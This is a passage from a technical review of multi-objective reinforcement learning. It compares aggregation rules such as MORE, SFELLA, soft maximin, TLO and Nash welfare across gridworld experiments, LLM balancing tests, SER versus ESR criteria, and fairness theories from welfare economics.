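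Smith and colleagues ran MORE and SFELLA on the original task, then a version with a fourth tile. Each step on this tile adds 0.1 gold and removes 0.018 food and 0.09 drink. Gold doesn't drain when the agent is elsewhere, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The researchers expected SFELLA to collect more gold because its curve doesn't level off for gains as MORE's does.

Each rule had 100 runs of 20,000 steps. The agents' performance had settled by about step 10,000, and the table covers the last 5,000 steps.

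| | MORE, no gold | SFELLA, no gold | MORE, with gold | SFELLA, with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on drink | 56.3% | 56.9% | 59.4% | 60.9% |
| Time on food | 10.6% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Time on gap | 33.1% | 32.3% | 29.5% | 27.6% |
| Time on gold | – | – | 0.081% | 0.080% |
| Drink gained | 7.05 | 6.85 | 7.85 | 7.95 |
| Food gained | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Gold gained | – | – | 0.41 | 0.40 |

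Each agent spent only about 4 of the 5,000 steps on the gold tile, and some of those visits may have been accidental, since the agents still made a few random moves. They had no reason to go there because a step on the tile gains 0.1 and loses 0.108, which is a net loss even when the two values are simply added.

The two rules also behave alike because their curves are nearly identical for small totals. MORE's average drink gain in the original task corresponds to a total of about 0.14, where both curves equal 0.131 once MORE's is shifted to pass through zero. They separate only at larger totals, reaching 0.63 for MORE and 0.69 for SFELLA at a total of 1.

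SFELLA collected significantly more food than MORE in both versions, but the difference was about 0.43 units over 5,000 steps, which an agent can gain in four or five steps on the food tile. In the original task, both agents also fell well short of the 5 units of food and 5 of drink they could have had by repeating the eight-step round trip. MORE ended with plenty of drink and hardly any food, which is worse by its own formula than 5 units of each, so imperfect learning may explain some of the difference between the rules.

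### Making the gold more valuable

In the next test, Smith and colleagues repeatedly doubled the value of the gold, from 0.1 to 1.6, and ran each agent ten times at each value. SFELLA collected substantially more gold than MORE at values of 0.2 and above. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258.4 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile, compared with 40.0 for MORE.

On those visits, SFELLA collected about 413 gold and MORE about 64. (Smith and colleagues give SFELLA's lead as 413.4, but that appears to be its total, and the lead is about 349.) SFELLA also spent about 235 fewer steps on the gap than MORE (1,620 against 1,855), which roughly equals the extra time it spent on gold.

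In exchange for the gold, SFELLA averaged about −2 in food and drink per 1,000 steps. Smith and colleagues consider this a small compromise, and it is small relative to the gold, but the agent was now running down its food and drink instead of building them up. Because the record fades, a steady loss of 0.002 per step never takes the record below about −0.2, even after 20,000 steps and a loss of 40 units. If the agent can exhaust its food and drink, it will run out without the record ever showing a serious shortage.

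A weighted-sum agent would behave much worse at this value. It would move to the gold tile and stay there, since each step adds 1.6 gold and uses up only 0.108 of food and drink. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, derive a similar result in an evolutionary model, where a fixed linear policy becomes almost certain to choose the task as the task's value rises, even in situations where people never reward that choice.

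### Why the MORE agent loses interest in gold

The MORE agent's visits to the gold tile peaked when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, then fell as its value rose further. Smith and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. More valuable gold makes a visit more attractive, but it also increases the agent's total, and the curve gives less weight to further gains as the total grows. The penalty in food and drink also rises exponentially as visits become more frequent.

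A rough calculation shows how this works. Let v be the gold from one step on the tile, and p the share of steps that the agent spends there. The gold record then averages about 100vp. The value of one more point of gold is the slope of the curve at that total, exp(−100vp) for MORE and 1/(1 + 100vp) for SFELLA. If the food and drink records are near zero, a visit costs about 0.108, and the agent should go on visiting until one more visit is worth only that much:

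MORE: v exp(−100vp) = 0.108
SFELLA: v/(1 + 100vp) = 0.108

Solving for p gives the following shares of time on the gold tile.

| Value of gold | MORE | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| 1.6 | 1.7% | 8.6% |

The agents in the experiment visited the gold less often than calculated, 0.8% of the time for MORE and 5.2% for SFELLA at the highest value. The calculation leaves out the time the agent needs to reach the gold and the growing weight of food and drink as they run low. It still reproduces the experimental pattern, in which MORE's visits peak between 0.2 and 0.4 and SFELLA's barely change between 0.8 and 1.6.

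MORE's turning point comes when the gold record passes 1. Above 1, raising v reduces the value of each point by more than it increases the points per visit. SFELLA's slope falls too slowly for this to happen. Smith and colleagues speculate that the SFELLA agent's visits might also decline if gold became valuable enough, but on this calculation they would only level off.

Whether MORE's behaviour is a fault depends on what the gold represents. A worker whose hourly pay quadruples might sensibly work fewer hours and still earn more. But if the gold were a medicine that many people needed, an agent that made fewer trips because each one did more good would be badly designed.

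### Balance at every step and balance over time

Smith and colleagues also think the time the agents spent on the gap suggests that an agent may have to give up some fairness in the short run to be better focused. In their view, the MORE agent keeps crossing the gap because it tries to keep food and drink balanced at every step, much as a person loses time by switching between tasks, while SFELLA lets the agent tolerate a temporary imbalance and make up for it later. They suggest more research on this trade-off between fairness and focus.

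The tile values show that switching wastes effort. An agent that eats for one step and drinks for five on each round trip gains 0.0010 of each resource per step. If it eats for ten steps and drinks for fifty, it gains 0.0016, because it crosses the gap much less often. But its drink falls by 0.9 while it eats. At that point the exponential curve gives drink about 2.5 times its normal weight, so an agent following MORE turns back well before ten steps have passed.

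It is less clear that the choice of curve explains the experiment's result. SFELLA treats losses exactly as MORE does, so a SFELLA agent is hardly more willing than a MORE agent to endure a long thirst. In the original task, the two agents' time on the gap did not differ significantly. With the gold tile at its base value, the difference was statistically clear but small, at 1.9 percentage points. Both agents also used the same fading record, so neither was literally balancing its needs at each step.

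A designer who wanted more patient agents could also change the discount rate or the scale of the scores, rather than the curve. These agents discounted future rewards by 10% per step, so a reward 20 steps away counted for only 12% of its value. A lower discount rate would give them more reason to finish a long meal. Multiplying all the scores by a small constant would put a temporary shortage of drink on a flatter part of the curve. Smith and colleagues didn't vary the discount rate or the scale in the foraging tasks.

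### Curiosity and survival

The agent can do without gold, but not without food or drink. MORE applies the same curve to all three. In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf added a distinction between needs and other objectives to balance an agent's curiosity against its survival. Designers often encourage exploration with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent may then explore at the expense of its basic needs, like a drone that runs out of battery while searching for new charging stations.

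Their rule, C-MORE, subtracts a constant cₖ from each objective before applying the exponential:

−Σ exp(−(xₖ − cₖ))

A positive constant makes the agent treat a need as less satisfied than it is. Al-Husaini and Rolf set the constant to 5 for energy and health and to 0 for curiosity. A low energy total therefore counts about 148 times (exp(5)) as much as an equally low curiosity total. The two have equal weight once the energy total is 5 points higher. Unlike an agent with a strict ranking, this one can satisfy some curiosity while it looks after its energy, if one route serves both.

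Al-Husaini and Rolf tested C-MORE and a weighted sum in a small gridworld and a larger one. The agent starts in a corner with modest resources nearby. Three richer cells and some harmful cells lie further away, and every move uses energy. In half of the tests, they added energy and health together to make the problem easier for the weighted sum. The table gives the share of steps on which a survival total was clearly negative, over ten runs of 100,000 steps each.

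| World | Survival objective | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small | Health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large | Energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large | Health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The C-MORE agent explored despite its caution. In the small world, it found the three rich cells faster and more consistently than the weighted-sum agent, and in the large world the two agents did about equally well.

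However, the comparison is less fair than it looks. C-MORE was built to give survival strong priority, and Al-Husaini and Rolf don't report the linear agent's weights. A linear agent with a much smaller weight on curiosity might also have survived, just as increasing the alignment weight solved the bottle and door tasks.

The size of the curiosity bonus is also uncertain. The printed formula and constants always give a bonus between about 7.5 and 7.9, yet curiosity totals were clearly negative on 23% of the weighted-sum agent's steps in one test. So the agents can't have used the formula as printed. The discrepancy matters because a weighted sum is sensitive to the size of the bonus relative to the rewards for energy and health.

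### Enough and too much

MORE and SFELLA both give *diminishing returns*. Another unit of food adds less and less, but it never does harm. For a living body this is wrong, since eating too much is bad for the same need that eating serves. Such a need has a *set point*, a target level that the body tries to stay near, and biologists call the process of staying near it homeostasis. If the level is x and the target is x*, the simplest score is

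−|x − x*|

With a set point, the score rises until the level reaches the target and then falls. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) associates set points with the basic needs of living things, and diminishing returns with open-ended means such as money. An agent with a set point for food has a reason to stop eating even when it has nothing else to do, whereas an agent with only diminishing returns keeps eating until something else is worth more.

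The designer can also apply a loss-averse curve to the distance from a set point. The exponential curve penalises one large shortfall more than two small ones with the same total, so the agent would rather be slightly short of both food and water than very short of one. Pihlakas wants safety objectives to work this way, as soft constraints whose weight grows exponentially with the deviation from the set point.

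Maximin is exactly right for what economists call *perfect complements*. A left shoe is worth almost nothing without a right one, so the value of a pile of shoes depends on whichever kind is scarcer. At the other extreme, a weighted sum is right for *perfect substitutes*, goods that can replace each other at a fixed rate. Food and drink are closer to complements than to substitutes, since no amount of food makes up for having no water. Pihlakas discusses complements but has not yet built a test of them.

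### Testing agents on set points

Pihlakas built eight main gridworld benchmarks around these ideas, with layouts that changed between episodes. In those with set points, the agent loses points when its food or drink level is too low or too high. He tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three neural network designs, and the language model GPT-4o mini. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on five of the tasks, including a preliminary one in which food has no upper limit.

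| Task | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food, drink and gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Sharing food with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

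GPT-4o mini and the best trained agents were nearly perfect when more food was always better, but did no better than an agent moving at random when there was a set point. Keeping the layout fixed helped somewhat, but the best trained agent still scored −72.91 with one set point and −169.57 with two. The handwritten rules did well on both tasks, so the tasks aren't inherently difficult.

These scores are not a reliable measure of how often GPT-4o mini fails, because Pihlakas could do only one run per benchmark, with one episode for practice and another for the test. The trained algorithms had 100 runs each. Even with that many runs, an average can hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did very well in 95% of runs and failed badly in the other 5%.

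All of the agents failed even with food alone, so balancing needs can't be the whole difficulty, and a better rule for combining them wouldn't have been enough to fix it. Pihlakas compared different agents but didn't test a weighted sum against MORE, SFELLA or a threshold.

### Language models that stop balancing

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) later removed the map, so a language model only had to read a few numbers and reply with the amounts to consume. The paper tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps on each. After every step, the models received their rewards, which already reflected the set points or the diminishing returns.

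Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. They often failed with two, even though the quantities were independent and a model could correct both in the same step. They typically did well for a while, then consumed far too much of one and neglected the other.

In one run, GPT-4o mini was 298 units above the target for the second quantity at step 29. It then raised its consumption by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was taking 325 units in a single step and was almost 11,000 units above the target. Random changes never moved the level by more than a few units per step. In another run, the model acted sensibly for about 40 steps, then took 3 or 4 units of the second quantity almost every step and finished 227 above the target.

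A different task had two open-ended goals with diminishing returns, and the model could collect at most 10 units per step. The best policy was to split the units about evenly between the goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first goal and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini had still abandoned the first goal by step 6.

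In the remaining task, the models harvested food that grew back more slowly when little was left. One model let the food grow to its maximum and then harvested too little. The other harvested too much but never used up the food.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that some runs succeeded to the end, but they report no failure rates because they aimed to illustrate the kinds of failure rather than rank the models. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

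They offer several explanations, none of which they tested. One is that developers train language models on rewards added up with fixed weights, so a model can often score well by pursuing one objective and neglecting the rest. This could help explain the result with two open-ended goals, where adding up the units gives a split of 10 and 0 the same total as an even split. It doesn't explain the failure with two set points. An agent that added the two penalties with equal weights would still have kept both quantities near their targets, because it never had to give up one for the other.

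Another proposed explanation is that the models copy their own recent actions. The steady increases of 5 units fit this better, since they look like a model continuing a number sequence. An agent trying to get as much as possible would have had no reason to go up in such small, regular steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also did not compare aggregation rules, so the idea that fixed weights are to blame remains untested. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy's rewards would be added up linearly, and the other's would each be passed through a concave function before being added. The test would then measure which copy kept balancing its goals for longer.

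## Space Traders: averaging before or after the rule is applied

Maximin can rank a gamble differently depending on whether the agent averages before or after applying the rule, as in the Deep Sea Treasure coin toss. Suppose the agent can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), or take (4, 4) for certain. If it averages first, the toss scores 5 and the certain option scores 4, so it prefers the toss. If it takes the minimum of each result first, the toss scores 0, so it prefers the certain option.

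Averaging first gives the *scalarised expected return* (SER), and applying the rule first gives the *expected scalarised return* (ESR). If X is the list of totals from one run and u is the rule, then

SER = u(E[X])
ESR = E[u(X)]

For a weighted sum, ESR and SER are equal. For a concave rule such as soft maximin, ESR is never higher than SER, and the gap can be large. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that a policy can be the best under SER and still have an ESR of 0 if it does well on one objective or the other but never on both in the same run. Soft maximin always ranks the coin toss above the certain option under SER, but under ESR it ranks the certain option higher once β is above about 0.082.

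ESR suits cases like the submarine crew's, where good results in other runs can't make up for a bad one. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who is choosing a treatment and cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients.

### A fair chance or a fair result

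Welfare economists make the same distinction between *ex ante* fairness, which concerns people's prospects before chance events are resolved, and *ex post* fairness, which concerns what they end up with. Peter Diamond gave an example in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem. A good has to go to one of two people, who would benefit from it equally. Giving it to the first person is as good as tossing a coin for it if options are ranked by Harsanyi's sum of utilities. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

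Maximin under SER ranks the toss above the direct gift, as Diamond does, because the toss gives each person an average of 0.5 and the direct gift leaves one of them with 0. Under ESR, any rule that treats the two people alike ranks the options equally, because either way one person gets the gift and the other gets nothing.

Diamond's preference is awkward to act on, though. Suppose the coin has landed and the first person has won. If the agent considers only what can still happen, it faces the same choice between giving the good to the first person and tossing a coin, so it should toss again. To stop, it has to consider that the second person could have won. In general, an SER agent has to weigh what might have happened as well as what still can, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't do.

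### Two journeys and a success threshold

*The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) uses a small task called Space Traders to study this problem. A trader carries cargo from planet A to planet B, then returns with the payment. The trader can make each journey in three ways.

| Route | A to B: success | A to B: time | B to A: success | B to A: time |
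|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6 (1 if it fails) | 90% | 8 (7 if it fails) |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The agent gets 1 point for returning home successfully and nothing before that. A failure ends the trip. The agent should succeed on at least 88% of trips and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. This objective is thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) under SER. ESR couldn't express it, because ESR applies the rule to each trip separately and a single trip scores either 1 or 0.

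Three of the nine possible policies meet the threshold. Taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds and takes 22 units of time. Going out indirectly and returning directly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 on average. Going out directly and returning indirectly also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 14.5, so it is the right choice.

The right choice would be different if the agent could randomise. If it teleported out and returned indirectly on 80% of trips, and went indirectly both ways on the rest, it would succeed 88% of the time and take only 11.2 units on average. Ding and colleagues rule this out because some applications require deterministic policies.

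### Why the agent takes the wrong route

A TLO agent with accurate Q-values still gets this wrong. On planet B, its accumulated success is 0 whichever route it took there, because only returning home earns a point. The indirect, direct and teleport routes home have success values of 1, 0.9 and 0.85. Teleporting falls below the threshold, so the agent takes the direct route, which is quicker than the indirect one.

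Because the agent will always return directly, its choice on planet A is in effect between overall success rates of 90%, 81% and 76.5%. Only the first passes, and it requires the indirect route out. The agent therefore takes 19.9 units of time to achieve a success rate that it could have achieved in 14.5. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had identified the danger of such *Pareto-dominated* results in environments where actions have random effects.

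The 88% target covers all trips, including those that end before planet B. If the outward journey fails 10% of the time, the return has to succeed more than 88% of the time to make up for it. Each step of the agent's reasoning still makes sense on its own, because a trader who has reached planet B has already survived the first journey, and a 90% chance of getting home from there is above 88%.

Ding and colleagues trained the agent 20 times, for 20,000 trips each. It ended with the right policy once and with the slower 90% policy 13 times. Twice it chose a policy that missed the threshold. They then let the learning rate, which determines how far each new result moves an estimate, shrink to zero during training. This made the estimates much steadier, and the agent chose the slower policy all 20 times.

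### Three attempted remedies

Their first remedy was a new reward signal, which deducts a point from the success score whenever a trip fails. The threshold becomes 0.76 on the new scale. An agent that flies out directly now arrives at planet B with an expected score of −0.1. Returning directly would add 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the agent takes the indirect route back. But when Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty for failing on the direct route out, the score at planet B was 0 again and the agent repeated its earlier mistake.

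The second remedy gave the agent statistics about all its trips. For each state, the agent estimated how often its trips reached that state and how the other trips turned out. On planet B, it could work out that returning directly would succeed on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all trips. This remedy solved the original task but failed when Ding and colleagues swapped the times of the two journeys, which made it best to go out indirectly and return directly. The statistics included exploratory trips that failed on the way out. If these trips lower the agent's estimated chance of reaching planet B below about 98%, a direct return appears to miss the threshold.

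The third remedy made the agent commit to one of the nine complete policies before setting off. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the right policy when the learning rate shrank to zero, with results for a constant rate in brackets.

| Method | Original task | Delayed penalty | Swapped times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 0 (1) | – | – |
| New reward signal | 20 (10) | 0 (0) | – |
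| Statistics on all trips | 20 (15) | – | 0 (0) |
| Committing to a whole policy | 20 (14) | 20 (10) | 19 (13) |

Only committing to a policy worked throughout, and it doesn't scale because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, there are 9 policies for two states, about 59,000 for ten and 3.5 billion for twenty.

The figures in brackets show how much harm noise does even when the agent compares whole policies. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, an estimate reflects roughly the last one or two hundred trips. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the estimate is typically off by about 0.02, which is also the distance between 0.90 and the threshold. The right policy will therefore often appear to miss the threshold. In one run, a policy with a true success rate of 81% looked like the best one after enough lucky trips in a row.

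### Averages that no run produces

ESR has a different problem with Q-values, which Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) call *value function interference* in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that keeps a Q-value for each objective learns the average scores that follow an action. Applying a non-linear rule to those averages can give a quite different result from applying it to each outcome's scores and then averaging.

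One example has three objectives and a rule that values each result at 2x₁ − x₂x₃. The first action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both results are worth 9. The second always leads to (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. But the agent learns an average of (7, −3, −3) for the first action, which is worth only 5, so it chooses the second action and loses 2 points every time. Only one trial with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the right action.

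Interference can occur even when the world has no randomness. Vamplew and colleagues had the agent choose between the two results worth 9 at a later step. Because the two were equally good, it picked between them at random, and its estimate for the earlier action again drifted towards (7, −3, −3). Always breaking the tie in the same way prevented many of the errors, but not all of them, because the action an agent ranks best keeps changing while it is still learning.

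Soft maximin can have the same problem in the opposite direction. Because it is concave, it rates the average of several results at least as highly as it rates those results on average, so interference makes the agent too optimistic. Suppose an action leads to a later choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Soft maximin rates these equally, so the agent may alternate between them and learn an average of (5, 5) for the earlier action. It then prefers that action to a certain (4, 4). At β = 1, every run gives the agent a result with a value of 0.69, while the option it rejected has a value of 4. Ties like this are likely under any rule that treats the objectives alike, since swapping two scores leaves the value unchanged.

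Soft maximin should cope better with another common error, Q-learning's tendency to overestimate. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still makes the same choices. Vamplew and colleagues tested other rules by adding the same amount to every score for ten trips from a version of Deep Sea Treasure. Even a small addition led TLO to make many wrong choices, because a trip just short of the threshold appeared to pass. Chebyshev scalarisation was less sensitive. Errors that differed from trip to trip were more disruptive for all three rules they tested. They didn't test soft maximin, but the exponential formula should be as safe as the weighted sum when the error is uniform, because shifting every score equally doesn't affect its choices. The same shift can change SFELLA's choices.

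### Loss aversion applied to averages

Smith and colleagues applied their loss-averse curves to Q-values, which are averages over possible outcomes, so their agents in effect followed SER. This makes the agents much less averse to rare disasters than the shape of the curve suggests. For example, a 1% chance of losing 10 points on the alignment objective is an average loss of 0.1, which the exponential curve turns into −0.105, close to the −0.1 it would contribute to a plain sum. If the agent applied the curve to each possible outcome and then averaged, the same risk would count as −220. For a designer who chose an exponential penalty to avoid rare catastrophes, whether averaging comes before or after the curve can matter more than the choice between ELA and SFELLA, which treat losses identically.

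Their gridworlds could hardly have revealed this. The only chance events are the dropped bottles, and the agent loses one alignment point for each bottle that breaks. With SFELLA, a 27% chance of breaking one counts as −0.31 under SER and −0.46 under ESR. Carrying the bottles one at a time is better in both cases, so the experiments don't show which criterion a careful agent needs. The gridworlds also have nothing like the outward journey in Space Traders, where a risk the agent has already survived should affect its next decision.

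Transforming the rewards can turn SER into ESR, but only if the agent does it in the right way. Bending each reward separately, as Smith and colleagues tried in their preprint, corresponds to neither criterion. *AETDICE* instead uses the change in the curved total, as Malerba and Mannion's agents do. If R is the total so far, r the new reward and F the curve, the agent receives

F(R + r) − F(R)

In the Doors task, opening a door then earns −1.72 and closing it earns +1.72, so the two cancel. Since the changes add up to F at the final total, their average over runs is exactly the ESR. Interference also disappears once the agent adds the curved scores into a single number, because two actions that tie then have the same value. However, a designer who wants a different curve has to retrain the agent.

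The soft maximin formula M_β and the plain sum of −exp(−βx) have been interchangeable until now because they always rank lists of scores the same way. Under ESR, they can rank gambles differently. For example, at β = 1, an agent might choose between a certain (1, 1) and an even chance of (0, 0) or (4, 4). The gamble has an average M_β of 2, against 1 for the certain option, so an agent using M_β takes the gamble. With the plain sum, the gamble averages −1.02 and the certain option scores −0.74, so the agent takes the certain option.

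The plain sum also doesn't depend on whether good scores occur together. Its average is the same for a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as for one between (10, 10) and (0, 0), because each objective is equally likely to score 10 or 0 in both. The average M_β is 0.69 for the first toss and 5 for the second. ELA and SFELLA both apply a curve to each objective separately and add the results, so under ESR they would guard against a bad result on each objective but wouldn't reward balance within a run.

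### Optimising the rule directly

Peng and colleagues avoid vector Q-values and instead calculate the best expected utility for every combination of state s, reward so far R and number of steps left t. They work backwards from the end. With no steps left, the value is the rule applied to R. Before that, leaving out discounting, it is

V(s, R, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)]

where s′ is the next state. Because R can take too many values to list, the algorithm rounds each total down to a multiple of α. For any permitted error ε, Peng and colleagues prove that a small enough α gives a policy whose ESR is within ε of the best possible. The calculation time grows in proportion to

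|S|² |A| (T/α)ᵈ

for |S| states, |A| actions, T steps and d objectives. The number of objectives is the main obstacle. With 100 steps and α = 1, (T/α)ᵈ is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

The guarantee requires that a small change in the totals never cause a large change in utility, which excludes a hard threshold. Soft maximin meets this requirement because its weights on the objectives always add up to 1, so changing the totals by a small amount changes M_β by no more than that amount, however high β is. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how the environment works. Peng and colleagues extend the proof to an agent that has to learn this by exploring, but don't test the extension.

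In tests on two gridworlds, the algorithm had the highest average score in 19 of 22 combinations of task, number of objectives and rule. It did worst with maximin. In a taxi task with two queues of passengers, the average number for the worse-off queue was 3.0, while alternating between the best policy for each queue achieved 4.1. The algorithm had apparently missed a better solution, because when it optimised a smooth rule close to the minimum on the same task, it scored 5.279, which is exactly what totals of 5 and 6 would give. It probably missed this solution because Peng and colleagues set α to 1. For two objectives and 100 steps, their proof would require an α of 0.005 to keep the error in the minimum below 1. The environments were also deterministic, so the tests don't show how the method performs when outcomes depend on chance.

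In *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function*, Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) apply a similar idea to agents that learn by adjusting their policy. They train the part of the agent that evaluates states to predict expected utility instead of expected scores, and report better results than earlier methods of the same type.

*AETDICE* covers both criteria with one formula:

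G(E[F(X)])

F is a curve applied to each run's totals, and G combines the averages of the results. The objective is SER if F leaves the totals unchanged and ESR if G just adds the averages. A designer can also make both nonlinear, for example with a loss-averse F that penalises disasters in single runs and a soft maximin G that keeps the objectives balanced overall. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It looks for the best overall mix of situations and actions, which avoids the step-by-step choices that go wrong in Space Traders.

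In a taxi task with two groups of passengers, the ESR agent served both groups in every episode. The SER agent served only one group per episode, chosen by chance, much like Diamond's coin. After 25 steps of one episode, with three trips already made for the first group, the ESR agent switched to the second group and the SER agent continued with the first. An agent trained on a compromise between the criteria sometimes switched and sometimes continued.

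The general method may perform worse than a simpler one when the designer needs only ESR. On a simulated four-legged robot, *AETDICE* scored 1,067 when optimising an ESR objective, while a standard learning algorithm scored 1,251 with the same transformed rewards.

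## Traffic lights and taxis: fairness between people

In the *AETDICE* taxi task, each objective stood for a group of passengers, so the rule for combining the groups' scores determines who gets a ride and who waits. Philosophers and economists have argued about such rules for much longer than AI researchers have, and many of their objections apply here too.

### Theories of distribution

Suppose each objective is one person's welfare. The equal-weight sum is then *utilitarianism*, which ranks options by total welfare, regardless of who receives it. ELA and SFELLA apply a concave function to each person's welfare and then add up the results. This gives *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1991.

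People usually associate maximin with John Rawls, but his *difference principle* is narrower. As set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), it allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it. It compares people by their shares of *primary goods* (things like income and wealth that are useful whatever a person's aims) rather than by their welfare. It also applies to a society's basic institutions rather than to single decisions, so minimising the longest wait at a traffic light is an example of maximin but not of the difference principle.

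Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use another rule from economics, the *generalised Gini rule*. It sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each position a smaller weight than the one before:

w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

If the weights are nearly equal, the weighted sum is close to the plain sum. If almost all the weight is on the worst-off person, it is close to maximin, and if each weight is vastly larger than the next, it behaves like leximin.

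The Gini rule is not prioritarian, because a person's weight depends on their rank. Suppose the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, from worst off to best off, and two people can have either (0, 10) or (2, 5). If a third person has 100 in both cases, the rule ranks (0, 10) higher, by 120 to 118. If the third person has 3 in both cases, it ranks (2, 5) higher, by 19 to 16. A prioritarian sum would rank the two options the same way whatever the third person had, because that person's term is the same for both options. Which is better depends on whether the problem with inequality is that some people are badly off or that they are worse off than others.

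### Absolute and relative inequality

The soft maximin formula M_β is well known in economics as the *Kolm-Pollak* welfare function, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. Horton and colleagues use a version of it to choose sites for supermarkets. Economists interpret its value as an *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. If two people score 10 and −3, this level is 1.52 at β = 0.1. Their average is 3.5, so under this rule, making them equal would be worth a fall of almost 2 points in the average. The difference between the average and the equivalent would stay the same if both people gained 100 points, so economists call this kind of inequality aversion *absolute*.

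The sum of logarithms is *Nash welfare*, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. It ranks options by the product of people's scores. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of that product for n people and gives the same ranking. Nash welfare's aversion to inequality is *relative*, so scores of 1 and 2 are as unequal as 50 and 100.

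Nash welfare makes no sense for negative scores, and a single score of zero makes the product zero. To avoid numerical problems, Fan and colleagues add a small constant λ and maximise Σ ln(xᵢ + λ). With λ = 1, this is SFELLA's formula for gains. SFELLA therefore combines two kinds of inequality aversion, a Kolm-Pollak rule for people with negative scores and a shifted Nash rule for people with positive scores.

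A thought experiment that the economist Arthur Okun published in 1975 illustrates this. Someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and the question is how much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. The table shows the answer for a very small transfer between two people whose scores are 2 points apart.

| Rule | From a person at −1 to one at −3 | From a person at 11 to one at 9 |
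|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0% | 0% |
| Gini, weights 2:1 | 50% | 50% |
| ELA | 86% | 86% |
| SFELLA | 86% | 17% |
| Nash welfare | undefined | 18% |
| Maximin | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |

Under SFELLA, a large loss is acceptable to reduce inequality among people below zero, but only a small one is acceptable to reduce it among people well above zero. Someone who cares mainly about relieving hardship could hold this view, but only if a score of zero marks the point where hardship begins for everyone.

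### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding up utilities. It assumes that the preferences of each person and of the group follow expected utility theory. It also assumes *Pareto indifference*, which means that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

Pareto indifference implies that the group's utility W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Now take two lists, u and v, and a gamble that gives u with probability p and v otherwise. Under expected utility, the gamble averages each person's utility and the group's utility in the same proportions:

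W(pu + (1 − p)v) = pW(u) + (1 − p)W(v)

Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, satisfies this for all lists and probabilities. The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal, or even positive. They are positive if the group also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Making them equal requires a common scale and a commitment to treat people alike.

Which premise soft maximin violates depends on whether the agent averages before or after applying it. Compare a certain (5, 5) with a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each person expects 5 either way, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent. Under ESR, soft maximin prefers the certain option, which violates Pareto indifference. Under SER, it is indifferent between the two options, but it ranks the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which it scores equally. Expected utility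 would rank the toss level with those outcomes, so under SER soft maximin violates expected utility for the group.

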